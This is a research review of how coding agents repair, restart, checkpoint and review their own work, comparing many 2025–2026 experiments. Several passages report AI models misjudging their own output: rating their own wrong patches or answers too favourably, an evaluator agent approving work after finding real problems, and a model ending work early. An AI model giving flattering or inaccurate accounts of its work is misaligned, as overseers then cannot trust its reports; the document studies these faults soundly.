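The researchers decided before the test that the guarded loop would succeed only if it accepted fewer wrong programs and its rate of accepted, correct programs was no more than 5 points lower. Wrong acceptances fell from one to zero, too small a change to show an improvement. The rate of accepted, correct programs fell by 3.0 points, but the confidence interval extended to a fall of 8.5 points, past the 5-point limit, so the loop did not meet the second condition either.

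Wu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with a rule that replaced the saved answer only if a new one received at least five more votes from eight checks. In a setting where the checks could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, Llama 3 8B started with 80.3% of its answers right and ended with 79.3% under this rule, but only 5.7% after five rounds of forced revision. In another setting, where repeated revision worked well, accuracy reached 81.0% under the rule and 87.5% with forced revision.

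### The inconclusive repository tests

The functions in these experiments are much smaller than most programs, so Gao and colleagues also tried the safeguards on 24 past bugs from nine Python projects. Four coding models had to search the files, edit them and run tests. Each model made 288 attempts, half with the safeguards and half without, and was limited to 15 actions and three revisions per attempt.

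| Model | Accepted without safeguards | Accepted with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5, of which 1 correct | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 3, all correct | 9, of which 3 correct |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0 | 6, all correct |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 0 | 4, all correct |

Only 27 of 1,152 attempts produced accepted results, too few to show whether the safeguards help. Most attempts by three of the models ran out of actions. The 32B model's six wrong results came from two bugs, where the safeguards' own tests accepted incorrect patches.

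The comparison also favoured the safeguards in one respect. With them on, the software could accept a saved checkpoint even if the agent never submitted it. This extra way to finish may explain some of the additional correct results.

Two further experiments with Devstral each used 576 attempts. One tested the safeguards separately, and the other varied the maximum number of revisions from one to eight. Neither found a significant effect. The model rarely reached the revision limit, so the second experiment provides little evidence about whether long loops are harmful.

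### Whether verified checkpoints help newer agents

Newer agents still break working code. *TensorBench* (2026) measured the share of patches that made at least one existing test fail. That share fell from 27.1% for Claude 4.6 to 16.1% for Claude 4.7, but rose from 28.1% for Codex 5.3 to 36.7% for Codex 5.4 before falling to 23.6% for Codex 5.5. Codex solved more tasks with each release, even when it also broke existing tests more often. In *SWE-CI* (2026), which tested models on long-term maintenance, most models completed fewer than a quarter of their tasks without making a passing test fail.

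Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested whether such failures affect later work. They gave agents the same maintenance task twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. Two-thirds of the versions containing agents' changes already failed tests from earlier tasks, and only 1.9% of the attempts that started from them ended with every test passing.

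When the inherited version passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. This is good evidence for checkpoints, although the researchers supplied the tests and the agents never saw them. An agent that decides for itself whether to save a version would usually have weaker checks.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found much the same over longer sequences. They gave series of 20 programming requests from real projects to ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Every request began in a new conversation but used the code left by the previous request, so each was a warm restart. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84.0% of individual requests but only 66.7% of the series, and it broke a previously passing test in 22.9% of the series. The other models did so in 28.1% to 42.8%.

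Agents failed about twice as often when they started from a broken version, partly because the requests that followed a failure were harder. Even on the same requests, the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower when Cuadron and Gupta had the agents start from the developers' code instead. Versions that had passed the hidden tests were nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code.

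After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. This raised the share of completed series by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, while starting again from the same code without the message did not help. The extra repair round also caused some new regressions, even though the rejections were accurate, and raised the share of series with a broken test by 3 to 9 points.

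Making feedback more specific was more efficient than adding rounds. With GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating the same rejection for up to eight rounds raised the share of repaired mistakes from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little gain after the fourth round. Telling a model once which tests had failed worked about as well as telling it only that something was wrong for three rounds.

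## Debugging with fresh starts on a fixed budget

Once further repairs bring little gain, a system with attempts left can discard the program and start over. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) tested a rule for when to do this, using cold restarts. The study later appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models*.

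### Predicting when repairs stop working

Adnan and Kuhn ran 18 models on the 164 HumanEval exercises. Each model wrote a program and, if it failed, received the error and tried again, for up to six attempts in all. For every attempt, the researchers divided the number of problems solved by the number still unsolved when the attempt began. They then fitted an exponential curve to the results:

*E*(*t*) = *E*0 · e^(−*λt*)

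Here *t* is the number of the repair, with the first draft as 0, and *E*0 is the share of problems that the first draft solves. A larger *λ* means that success per attempt falls faster. To find when it will have fallen by *θ* percent, set e^(−*λt*) equal to 1 − *θ*/100 and solve for *t*, rounding up to a whole attempt:

*t* = ln(100 / (100 − *θ*)) / *λ*

Llama 3.1 8B has a *λ* of 1.1142. For a 50% loss, *t* is 0.693 / 1.1142 = 0.62, which rounds up to 1. For an 80% loss, *t* is 1.609 / 1.1142 = 1.44, which rounds up to 2. The rule therefore restarts this model very early. Codestral 22B has a lower *λ* of 0.3388, so its restart points are 3 and 5. Restarting at 5 leaves room for at most one fresh attempt.

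HumanEval was published in 2021, and strong models have nearly saturated it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 93.9% of the problems with its first drafts and almost immediately reached 100%, which left too few failures to fit a curve.

### What the restarts gained

Adnan and Kuhn tried the restarts on nine models. Every condition had the same budget of six attempts.

| Model | Restart points (50% and 80% loss) | No restart | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
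|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2 and 4 | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 1 and 2 | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 and 2 | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 1 and 2 | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 1 and 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Codestral 22B | 3 and 5 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 and 3 | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2 and 4 | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
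| Devstral 24B | 2 and 3 | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

The average gain was 4.0 points with the earlier restart and 3.5 with the later one. Nearly all of the 4.0-point gain came from the five weakest models, which improved by 4.3 to 9.8 points. The other four models' scores changed by −0.6 to +1.0 points.

According to the paper's text, all six models improved, but its table lists nine, and Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem with the earlier restart. The text also gives Llama's best score as 82.82%, which is impossible with 164 problems. The table gives 82.32%, or 135 problems solved.

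Changes of a point or so could easily be chance. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three runs for Qwen2.5-Coder on the same benchmark. Llama's gain of 16 problems and DeepSeek's gain of 13 are much harder to attribute to chance.

The restarts didn't increase token use for the two models for which the paper gives figures. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 used about 89,000 tokens on average with restarts and 108,289 without. Codestral used about 94,000 with restarts and 97,000 without.

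These results support restarting early more than they support the formula. At the 50% threshold, the formula's restart point was attempt 1 or 2 for eight of the nine models, and Adnan and Kuhn didn't compare it with a fixed rule such as "restart after the first failed repair". They also fitted the curves on the same problems they used to test the restarts.

### Why success falls even without harmful context

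Each attempt in *The Debugging Decay Index* counts only the problems still unsolved, as the pseudocode in its appendix confirms. The easier problems are solved first, so later attempts face a harder set. Adnan and Kuhn nevertheless interpret the falling curve as a loss of debugging ability, with most models losing 60% to 80% of it within two or three attempts.

Suppose that on each attempt, a model has an 80% chance of solving any one of 50 problems and a 10% chance of solving any one of another 50. These chances never change, and each attempt starts from the task alone.

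| Attempt | Easy problems left | Hard problems left | Expected solutions | Success among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 + 5 = 45 | 45% |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 | 23% |
| 3 | 2 | 40.5 | 1.6 + 4.05 = 5.65 | 13% |

An exponential curve through the first two values has a *λ* of 0.68, which is within the range Adnan and Kuhn found for real models. Their rule would then call for a restart at attempt 2, but a restart would change nothing because there is no earlier context to clear.

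Real repair data look similar. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) lists how many HumanEval problems each model first solved in each round. Llama 3.1 8B solved 110 of 164 problems on the first attempt (67%), then 10 of the remaining 54 (19%), 4 of 44 (9%), 1 of 40 (3%) and 1 of 39 (3%) in the next four rounds. Either harmful context or selection alone could produce this decline.

Success per attempt can decline even without a long history in the context. The system that Adnan, Xu and Kuhn built keeps only the problem and the latest attempt, and its success per attempt still fell exponentially. They suggest that strong models solve the problems they can in early attempts, leaving "fewer tractable problems" for later ones.

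The restart scores are better evidence of harm than the curve is. Selection affects runs with and without a restart equally, so it can't explain why Llama solved 16 more problems with a restart on the same budget. However, the scores don't show that the repairs before the restart were worth making, because six independent attempts might have solved even more.

That missing condition would also help separate the two explanations. If success among the remaining problems fell just as fast with independent attempts, selection alone could explain the curve. If it fell more slowly, the old context would probably explain at least part of the difference.

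### Tests that include independent attempts

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* includes this control. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python problems from MBPP+, with up to eight retries after a failed first draft. The table gives the share of problems solved, followed by the number of tokens written.

| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
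| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

About half of the total gain came in the first two retries, and by the seventh the gains had almost stopped. This happened in every condition, including the one where the model never saw an old program, so declining returns alone are not a sign of harmful context.

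However, showing the 1.5B model the old program lowered its score by 6.1 points compared with starting again. Showing it solutions to other problems had no measurable effect, so the extra length is probably not the cause. The drop was larger when the first draft was more likely to be wrong. It reached 13.8 points for a small DeepSeek model that solved 20% of the problems at first, but was only 1.9 points for the 7B Qwen model, which solved 71%.

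Whether repair appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. For the 1.5B model, repair with test output scores 12.2 points higher than stopping after one draft, but 6.1 points lower than making the same number of fresh attempts.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied only difficult cases: 290 pairings of a problem with a small model whose eight earlier programs had all failed the visible tests. Given four more attempts, the models solved 26 cases when they started again and 8 when they saw a failed program with no further information. They also solved 26 when they saw the failed program along with facts from running it, so accurate evidence offset the harm of seeing the program but gave no overall advantage over discarding it.

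*Try Again, Don't Look Back*, by contrast, found no clear benefit from test output over a bare notice of failure. İşcan's result for the added facts also reversed in a small separate sample, so it remains uncertain whether those facts help models of this size.

Models that reason before answering can also do better with independent attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared independent and sequential attempts on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems. Independent attempts were consistently better for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models. Extra sequential attempts helped Gemini when each one built only on the latest solution, but not when the model saw all its previous solutions. Selection can't easily explain that difference, because both versions started from the same problems.

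### When repair beats starting again

The dispute over whether to repair programs or sample new ones dates from the GPT-4 era. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using the same number of generated programs and found that the split between first drafts and repairs mattered. When GPT-4 wrote 10 first drafts and repaired each once, its pass rate on the APPS benchmark was 1.05 times that of 20 independent attempts. With two first drafts and 10 repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 independent attempts.

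Better feedback made repair more useful. Repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time when people explained the bugs, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 did. *Dr. Boot* (2025) trained models to repair programs, but on the simple MBPP problems this rarely beat taking twice as many independent samples. On the harder APPS problems, repair came close to matching the extra sampling and sometimes beat it.

Arimbur's results with newer models are more favourable to repair. Each model had five attempts per HumanEval problem:

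| Model | Solved by repair | Tokens | Solved by independent attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens, but the comparison is unfair because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the independent condition drew all five samples even if the first was correct. If Qwen3 32B had also stopped after a success in the independent condition, and had solved as many problems on the first try as it did in the repair condition, it would have needed about 164 first samples and at most four more for each of the 20 failures. At about 270 tokens per sample, that is roughly 66,000 tokens, compared with 102,000 for repair.

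The accuracy figures are also uncertain. The independent attempts used a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, so feedback wasn't the only difference between them and repair. Fresh starts need some randomness, because without it the models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* returned exactly the same program every time. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair led by 2.4 points, but that is only four problems, and the model's first-draft score alone varied between 81.1% and 84.1% across runs.

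However, Arimbur's main test used a basic repair prompt. When told to work out the cause of the error before fixing it, Llama 3.3 70B reached 96.3% after two repairs. A good repair prompt may therefore help a capable model more than several fresh attempts.

Very narrow repairs succeeded less often than fresh attempts, even with larger models. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) used test results to find the most suspicious lines in a program, removed them and asked the model to fill the gap. Across 177 failed programs from three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters, 4.4% of these edits succeeded, compared with 10.1% of fresh attempts.

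An edit used about 22 tokens and a fresh attempt 371, so 16 edits used slightly fewer tokens than one fresh attempt. Together, the 16 edits solved only 6.8% of the cases, fewer than a single fresh attempt did. In almost half of the edits, the model wrote back the exact lines Jha had removed. The model saw the surrounding code but no explanation of the failure, so ordinary repair with a test report could do better. Jha also cites an opposite result for multi-agent systems, in which targeted changes repaired 20.15% of failed runs and unguided reruns repaired 6.90%.

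Of the 488 failed programs that Jha collected, 212 passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones, so they would have triggered neither a repair loop nor a restart rule.

### Several diagnoses or one with better evidence

A system can also keep the program and vary the diagnosis. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Amazon that diagnoses warehouse alarms. A model writes a small program for each of the 44 decisions in a written procedure. The software tests each program on past cases with known answers, and the model has up to three rounds to repair it.

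The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to compare three repair strategies. The model worked directly from the list of failed cases, wrote one diagnosis first (reflection), or wrote three independent diagnoses and tried a repair from each (branching). With branching, the software kept the repair that failed the fewest cases.

Each strategy ran with and without a trace, which is a record of an agent making the same decision with live data. The trace included the agent's code, the data the agent received and whether its conclusion was right. The figures below are the share of programs that were right on every case in a separate test set, averaged over 30 runs.

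| Repair strategy | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| From the failed cases alone | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Reflection | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Branching | 94.3% | 94.4% |

With a trace, reflection and branching were equally accurate, but reflection used 395,000 tokens and branching used 496,000. Without a trace, branching reached 94.3% in three rounds, while reflection needed ten rounds and 556,000 tokens. Trying several diagnoses apparently made up for the missing trace, because running the tests could identify a good one. When the model could see the real data in a trace, one diagnosis was usually enough.

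Branching didn't help every model. Without a trace, GLM-4.7 scored 89.3% with four rounds of single repairs and 87.0% with three rounds of branching, which used 55% more tokens. The branches in each round started from the same faulty program, so the experiment compares ways of diagnosing a fault and doesn't test cold restarts.

Most of the remaining errors came from four of the 44 decisions. For three, neither the instructions nor the practice cases covered certain unusual inputs, so the repair loop never received a relevant failure. The fourth had ambiguous instructions, and the loop replaced nearly correct code with a worse version that failed fewer practice cases. Adding the missing cases raised the overall score from 94.5% to 96.6%, and clarifying the instructions raised it to 99.9%.

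## Reviewing a draft in a new session

A review requires the draft, which a cold restart discards, but not the history of how it was written. Software can therefore open a new session, supply only the draft and prompt the model to list the errors. The original session or another new one can then correct them.

In the `stats.py` example, a reviewer that isn't given the task can't know what the function should return for a short list, or whether dividing by *n* is intentional. Clearing the context can remove requirements along with the misleading reasoning.

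### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears in their own reply. In one version, the error was in the user's message and the model answered it. In the other, the same error was in the model's own reply, and the model continued writing from there. An easy item states that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right answer, and called the relative loss the self-correction blind spot:

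blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On grade-school maths, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors in the user's message but only 1.9% of those in its own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 97%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length and three sets of problems, from trivial questions to difficult maths. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

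The models could correct many of these errors with little help. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%, even though the error was still in the model's own reply. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3 14B recovered from 11.7% of errors in its own reply with thinking off and 84.3% with thinking on. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since examples for reasoning models often show a mistake followed by a correction and ordinary examples rarely do.

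The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models miss their own errors in practice, as Tsui acknowledges. The errors were planted, and nobody asked the model to check its reply. A user who requests a review also starts a new turn. Tsui separately took errors that three small models had made on their own and moved them to the user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### Rating a finished patch

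*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to an actual review. Models wrote patches for bugs in real software projects and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. They gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, in a follow-up turn, or in a new session where the patch appeared in the user's message. The projects' tests determined which patches were correct.

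The researchers measured the chance that a correct patch gets a higher rating than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for random ratings. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the figure was 0.99 in a new session, 0.92 in a follow-up turn and 0.89 in the same reply. The ratings of wrong patches rose the most. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the software presented them as Claude's own earlier output, so a patch's position in the conversation doesn't explain the bias by itself.

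In a related test where models rated the security risk of patches, telling a model that it had written the patch usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result for reasoning models, but those models could fix an error while still working towards an answer, whereas the models in this test were judging work they had already finished.

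A score of 0.99 is nearly perfect, so the patches were probably easy to tell apart. Reviewers did far worse when they had to find the errors themselves.

### Thirty drafts with planted errors

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 artifacts in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors (150 in total): a false fact, a contradiction, something unsuited to the intended setting, something a reader would misunderstand, and an omission. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

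One of the functions counts working days in Korea, and one of its planted errors makes it count Saturdays. Suppose a reviewer reports four problems in this function and two of them match planted errors:

- precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, 2/4 = 50%
- recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found, 2/5 = 40%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 44%

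F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a reviewer can't score well by reporting everything or by reporting only the most obvious error. Real problems that Song didn't plant count as false alarms, so measured precision is somewhat lower than actual precision.

| What the reviewer saw | Problems reported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The artifact only, in a new session | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
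| The full history of the session that produced it | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The artifact and the original prompt, in a new session | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The full history and a first review, for a second review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Reviewers found 40% to 50% of the false facts but only 9% to 18% of the errors where something didn't suit its context. The scoring program may account for some of the misses, because it matched reports to planted errors by line number and keywords and could overlook a correct report that used different words.

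### What the correction changed

These are the figures from the paper's second version. The first version reported that the new session beat all three alternatives, but it had tested only the first run for statistical significance. When Song later checked the records, one run of the single same-session review looked doubtful. In that run, 92% of the reported problems appeared word for word inside the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output and excluded the run. The F1 scores for each run also varied widely:

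| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, once | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| New session, with the original prompt | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

After the correction, the new session's advantage was statistically significant only over the repeated same-session review (p = 0.004). Its advantages over the reviewer with the original prompt (p = 0.057) and over a single same-session review (p = 0.26) were not significant. All three would have been significant with the doubtful run included.

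Even the surviving result depends heavily on the first run. The new session led the repeated review by 18.5 points in run 1 and 2.5 in run 2, but trailed it by 0.2 in run 3. The other runs are also unverified because the records contain no raw model output.

Reviewers in new sessions wrote in English, while those in the original session wrote in Korean, which further complicates the comparison. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program may have missed correct reports in English because it compared keywords with a Korean answer key.

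The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a new session to find more errors than one ordinary request for a review. A better reason to use one may be that the model has less text to read. Song estimates about 5,000 tokens for a new review session, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical session that has produced a draft.

### Adding more rounds of review

In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song tested whether a second, separate reviewer finds what the first one missed. Song used the same artifacts and model as before, but the reviews were new and, this time, nearly all in Korean. In the two-round versions, the score covered the problems reported in both rounds.

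| Review | Problems reported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new session | 9.3 | 29.7% | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| A second reviewer who also sees questions from the first | 15.4 | 19.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| A second reviewer who sees the questions and an author's answers | 15.2 | 20.4% | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| A second reviewer who sees only the artifact | 18.4 | 16.8% | 62.0% | 26.3% |

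The second round found a few more errors and raised many more false alarms. With questions and answers, it found an average of 0.37 more planted errors per artifact and raised 3.24 more false alarms, or about nine false alarms for each new error. Song concludes that one round is best, but that conclusion depends on F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. Someone checking a payment system might accept nine false alarms to catch one more bug.

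The scoring also made the second round look worse than it was. If two reviewers reported the same planted error, the second report lowered precision. This affected the two independent reviewers most, because they often found the same errors. Without the duplicates, the F1 calculated from the paper's averages is about 41% for one review and 35% for two independent ones, which roughly halves the gap.

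Song also describes reviewers who drifted from judging the artifact to judging the earlier discussion. In one pilot case, three of the second reviewer's four new findings criticised the author's answers. But the prompt had told the reviewer to check those answers, so it was partly following instructions. When a new prompt told reviewers to look only for errors in the artifact, false alarms fell slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

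The follow-up cites the first paper's uncorrected results as its foundation, including the claim that a review in a new session significantly beats a single same-session review (28.6% against 24.6%). The correction removes the support for this result. The follow-up's comparison between one round and two doesn't depend on that claim, because all its reviews took place in new sessions and none of its scores come from the earlier records.

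The single new-session review found 52.9% of the planted errors, nearly twice the 27.1% found in the first study. Song attributes the higher scores to a better matching program. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers also reported twice as many problems, and the matching program doesn't affect that number.

Running reviews in parallel worked slightly better than running them in sequence. When Song counted a problem only if at least two of three independent reviews reported it, F1 rose to 39.3%. That was 1.7 points higher than with a single review, but it took three times the work.

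### Self-bias without a transcript

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far models overrate their own work by subtracting a human rater's score from the model's score for the same text. On a translation task scored from −25 to 0, this bias grew for all three models over ten rounds of refinement: from 8.1 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

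One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's first translation reversed this, describing rats that had developed diabetes. The human rater and GPT-4 both scored it −11. After two refinements, the wording had changed but the meaning was still reversed. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

At each step in this experiment, the models saw only the latest draft or feedback, so a long transcript can't have caused the growing bias. The acceptance rule probably contributed, because the loop kept a new draft only if the model scored it higher than the previous one. This selects drafts that the model overrates as well as drafts that are better. The model's scores rose while the human scores showed no measurable improvement.

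More accurate feedback reduced the bias. Xu and colleagues used a separate program that had access to a correct translation and marked the errors without giving the corrections. With its feedback, GPT-4 fixed the sentence about the mice, and the human score rose from −11 to −1 in two refinements. Larger versions of Llama 2 were also less biased. All these models are now old, and we can infer little from the sizes of their biases about those of 2026 models.

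### What a new session shares with the author

A new session of the same model has the same weights as the session that wrote the draft, so it lacks the same facts and tends to misread the same kinds of problems.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a new context and without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

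Even when the models worked on the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. In a five-round loop of answering and checking, the models on every dataset ended up accepting a wrong answer for at least two-thirds of the questions they had first answered wrong. These rates are probably higher than in a typical review, because the models accepted wrong answers less often on general images than on medical ones.

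A reviewer from another model family may have different weaknesses. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models judge their own answers, answers from related models and answers from other families. The reviewer saw only the problem and the answer. They measured how much accuracy would rise if a system kept generating answers until the reviewer accepted one. If a model is right 60% of the time and 70% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 10 percentage points.

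Gains from review were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Training Qwen models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but better at judging other families' answers. Self-review may help less partly because these models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

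A different reviewer also has to be good enough at finding errors. In the code repair experiment by Gao and colleagues, the judge from another family accepted far more wrong programs than the judges from the same family as the model that wrote them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which used difficult maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own answers. But Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models compared, couldn't reliably find errors in the stronger models' work. All three found Claude's errors easier to identify, so part of the difficulty is that stronger models' errors are harder to find.

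A model can review its own work better if it gets a narrower question. Jin and colleagues had a model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one. A new session then looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and the software kept the original answer only if the observation supported it. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the original answer. For code, running a test can provide similar evidence without relying on the model to judge the result.

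## What to pass to a fresh session: two coding-agent designs

A reviewer in a new session needs little more than the draft and the task. A new session that continues the work also needs a record of what is finished, what failed and what comes next. Without the old transcript, it depends on the files the previous session left, and any mistakes in them can carry over.

Two coding-agent designs make nearly opposite choices about those files. Anthropic's system for long projects passed on the code along with written progress notes. The system in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) passes on code edits but no account of why the agent made them.

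### One feature per session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025) describes the first design. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its context, runs its tools and decides when it stops. In this one, the first session turns the user's request into a list of features. It also sets up a code repository, a script that starts the application, and a progress file. Every later session builds one feature. Prabaker and Wilson, who work at Anthropic, explain the cycle in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026):

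1. The session reads the progress file and the history of saved code changes.
2. It runs the startup script and a quick test to confirm that the application still works.
3. It picks one feature whose tests don't pass yet.
4. It writes the code and tries the feature in a browser.
5. If the feature works, it saves the code and marks the feature as passing.
6. It updates the progress file, and the harness opens a new session for the next feature.

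The progress file is a note to the next session on what has been done and what comes next. The feature list defines what counts as finished. For a chat application, one entry might require that a user can send a message, see it appear, and still find it there after reloading the page. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than an ordinary text file.

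Each session in this cycle is a warm restart. With compaction, the model instead continues from a summary of its own conversation, whose contents are chosen before anyone knows which details will matter. VibeCodeHQ relays an example from an Anthropic employee in which automatic compaction after a long debugging session drops a warning, and the user's next request is about that warning.

A handoff note can omit the same warning. To make such losses reversible, the system described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* stores the complete log outside the context. The model can then look up earlier events, but this helps only if it has some reason to look.

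### Why Anthropic added resets and then dropped them

The resets addressed a fault in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Anthropic reports that this model tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it judged to be its context limit, which engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't solve this, so they cleared the context completely between sessions. This kept the model working, but made the harness slower and more complicated, and used more tokens.

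Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, saw the same behaviour. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and part of Cognition's fix was to turn on a much larger context window. The model's estimate of its remaining space therefore seems to have affected its behaviour, regardless of what the conversation contained.

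Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped ending work early, so Anthropic removed the resets and ran one continuous session with automatic compaction. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic writes that the resets "had become dead weight". Both articles place the change at Opus 4.5, but Prabaker and Wilson place it one model later in their talk, at Opus 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't give success rates with and without resets for either model. Its account is good evidence that a harness can stay in use after the model no longer has the fault it was built to handle, but it provides little evidence about contextual drag. The engineers removed resets because the model no longer stopped early, and they didn't test whether it still repeated errors in its context.

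### Errors that start in the plan

A reset can't remove a mistake from a plan that every session reads. Suppose the plan for the chat application specifies that messages are stored only in the browser's memory. The sessions that build search and notifications would both write code that depends on that choice. When the reload test finally fails, someone has to change the storage, search and notification code.

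Anthropic's first harness was vulnerable to this because its opening session could list hundreds of features. As Prabaker and Wilson explain, later sessions had to carry out any design mistakes in that list. Anthropic's next system used three agents: a planner, a generator that wrote the code and an evaluator that tested it. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product description, but Anthropic prompted it to avoid detailed technical decisions, out of concern that errors in a detailed plan would carry through into the code.

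Just before each stage, the generator and evaluator exchange files until they agree on what the generator will build and how the evaluator will test it. For the level editor of a game-making application, they agreed on 27 criteria. The agents therefore make technical decisions when they know more about the existing code, though Anthropic doesn't report comparing vague plans with detailed ones.

Anthropic separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tended to praise their own work. The evaluator clicks through the running application and fails a stage if any score falls below a fixed threshold. In early runs, it found real problems, then concluded they were minor and approved the work. Engineers read its logs and rewrote its prompt over several rounds before they found its judgments reasonable.

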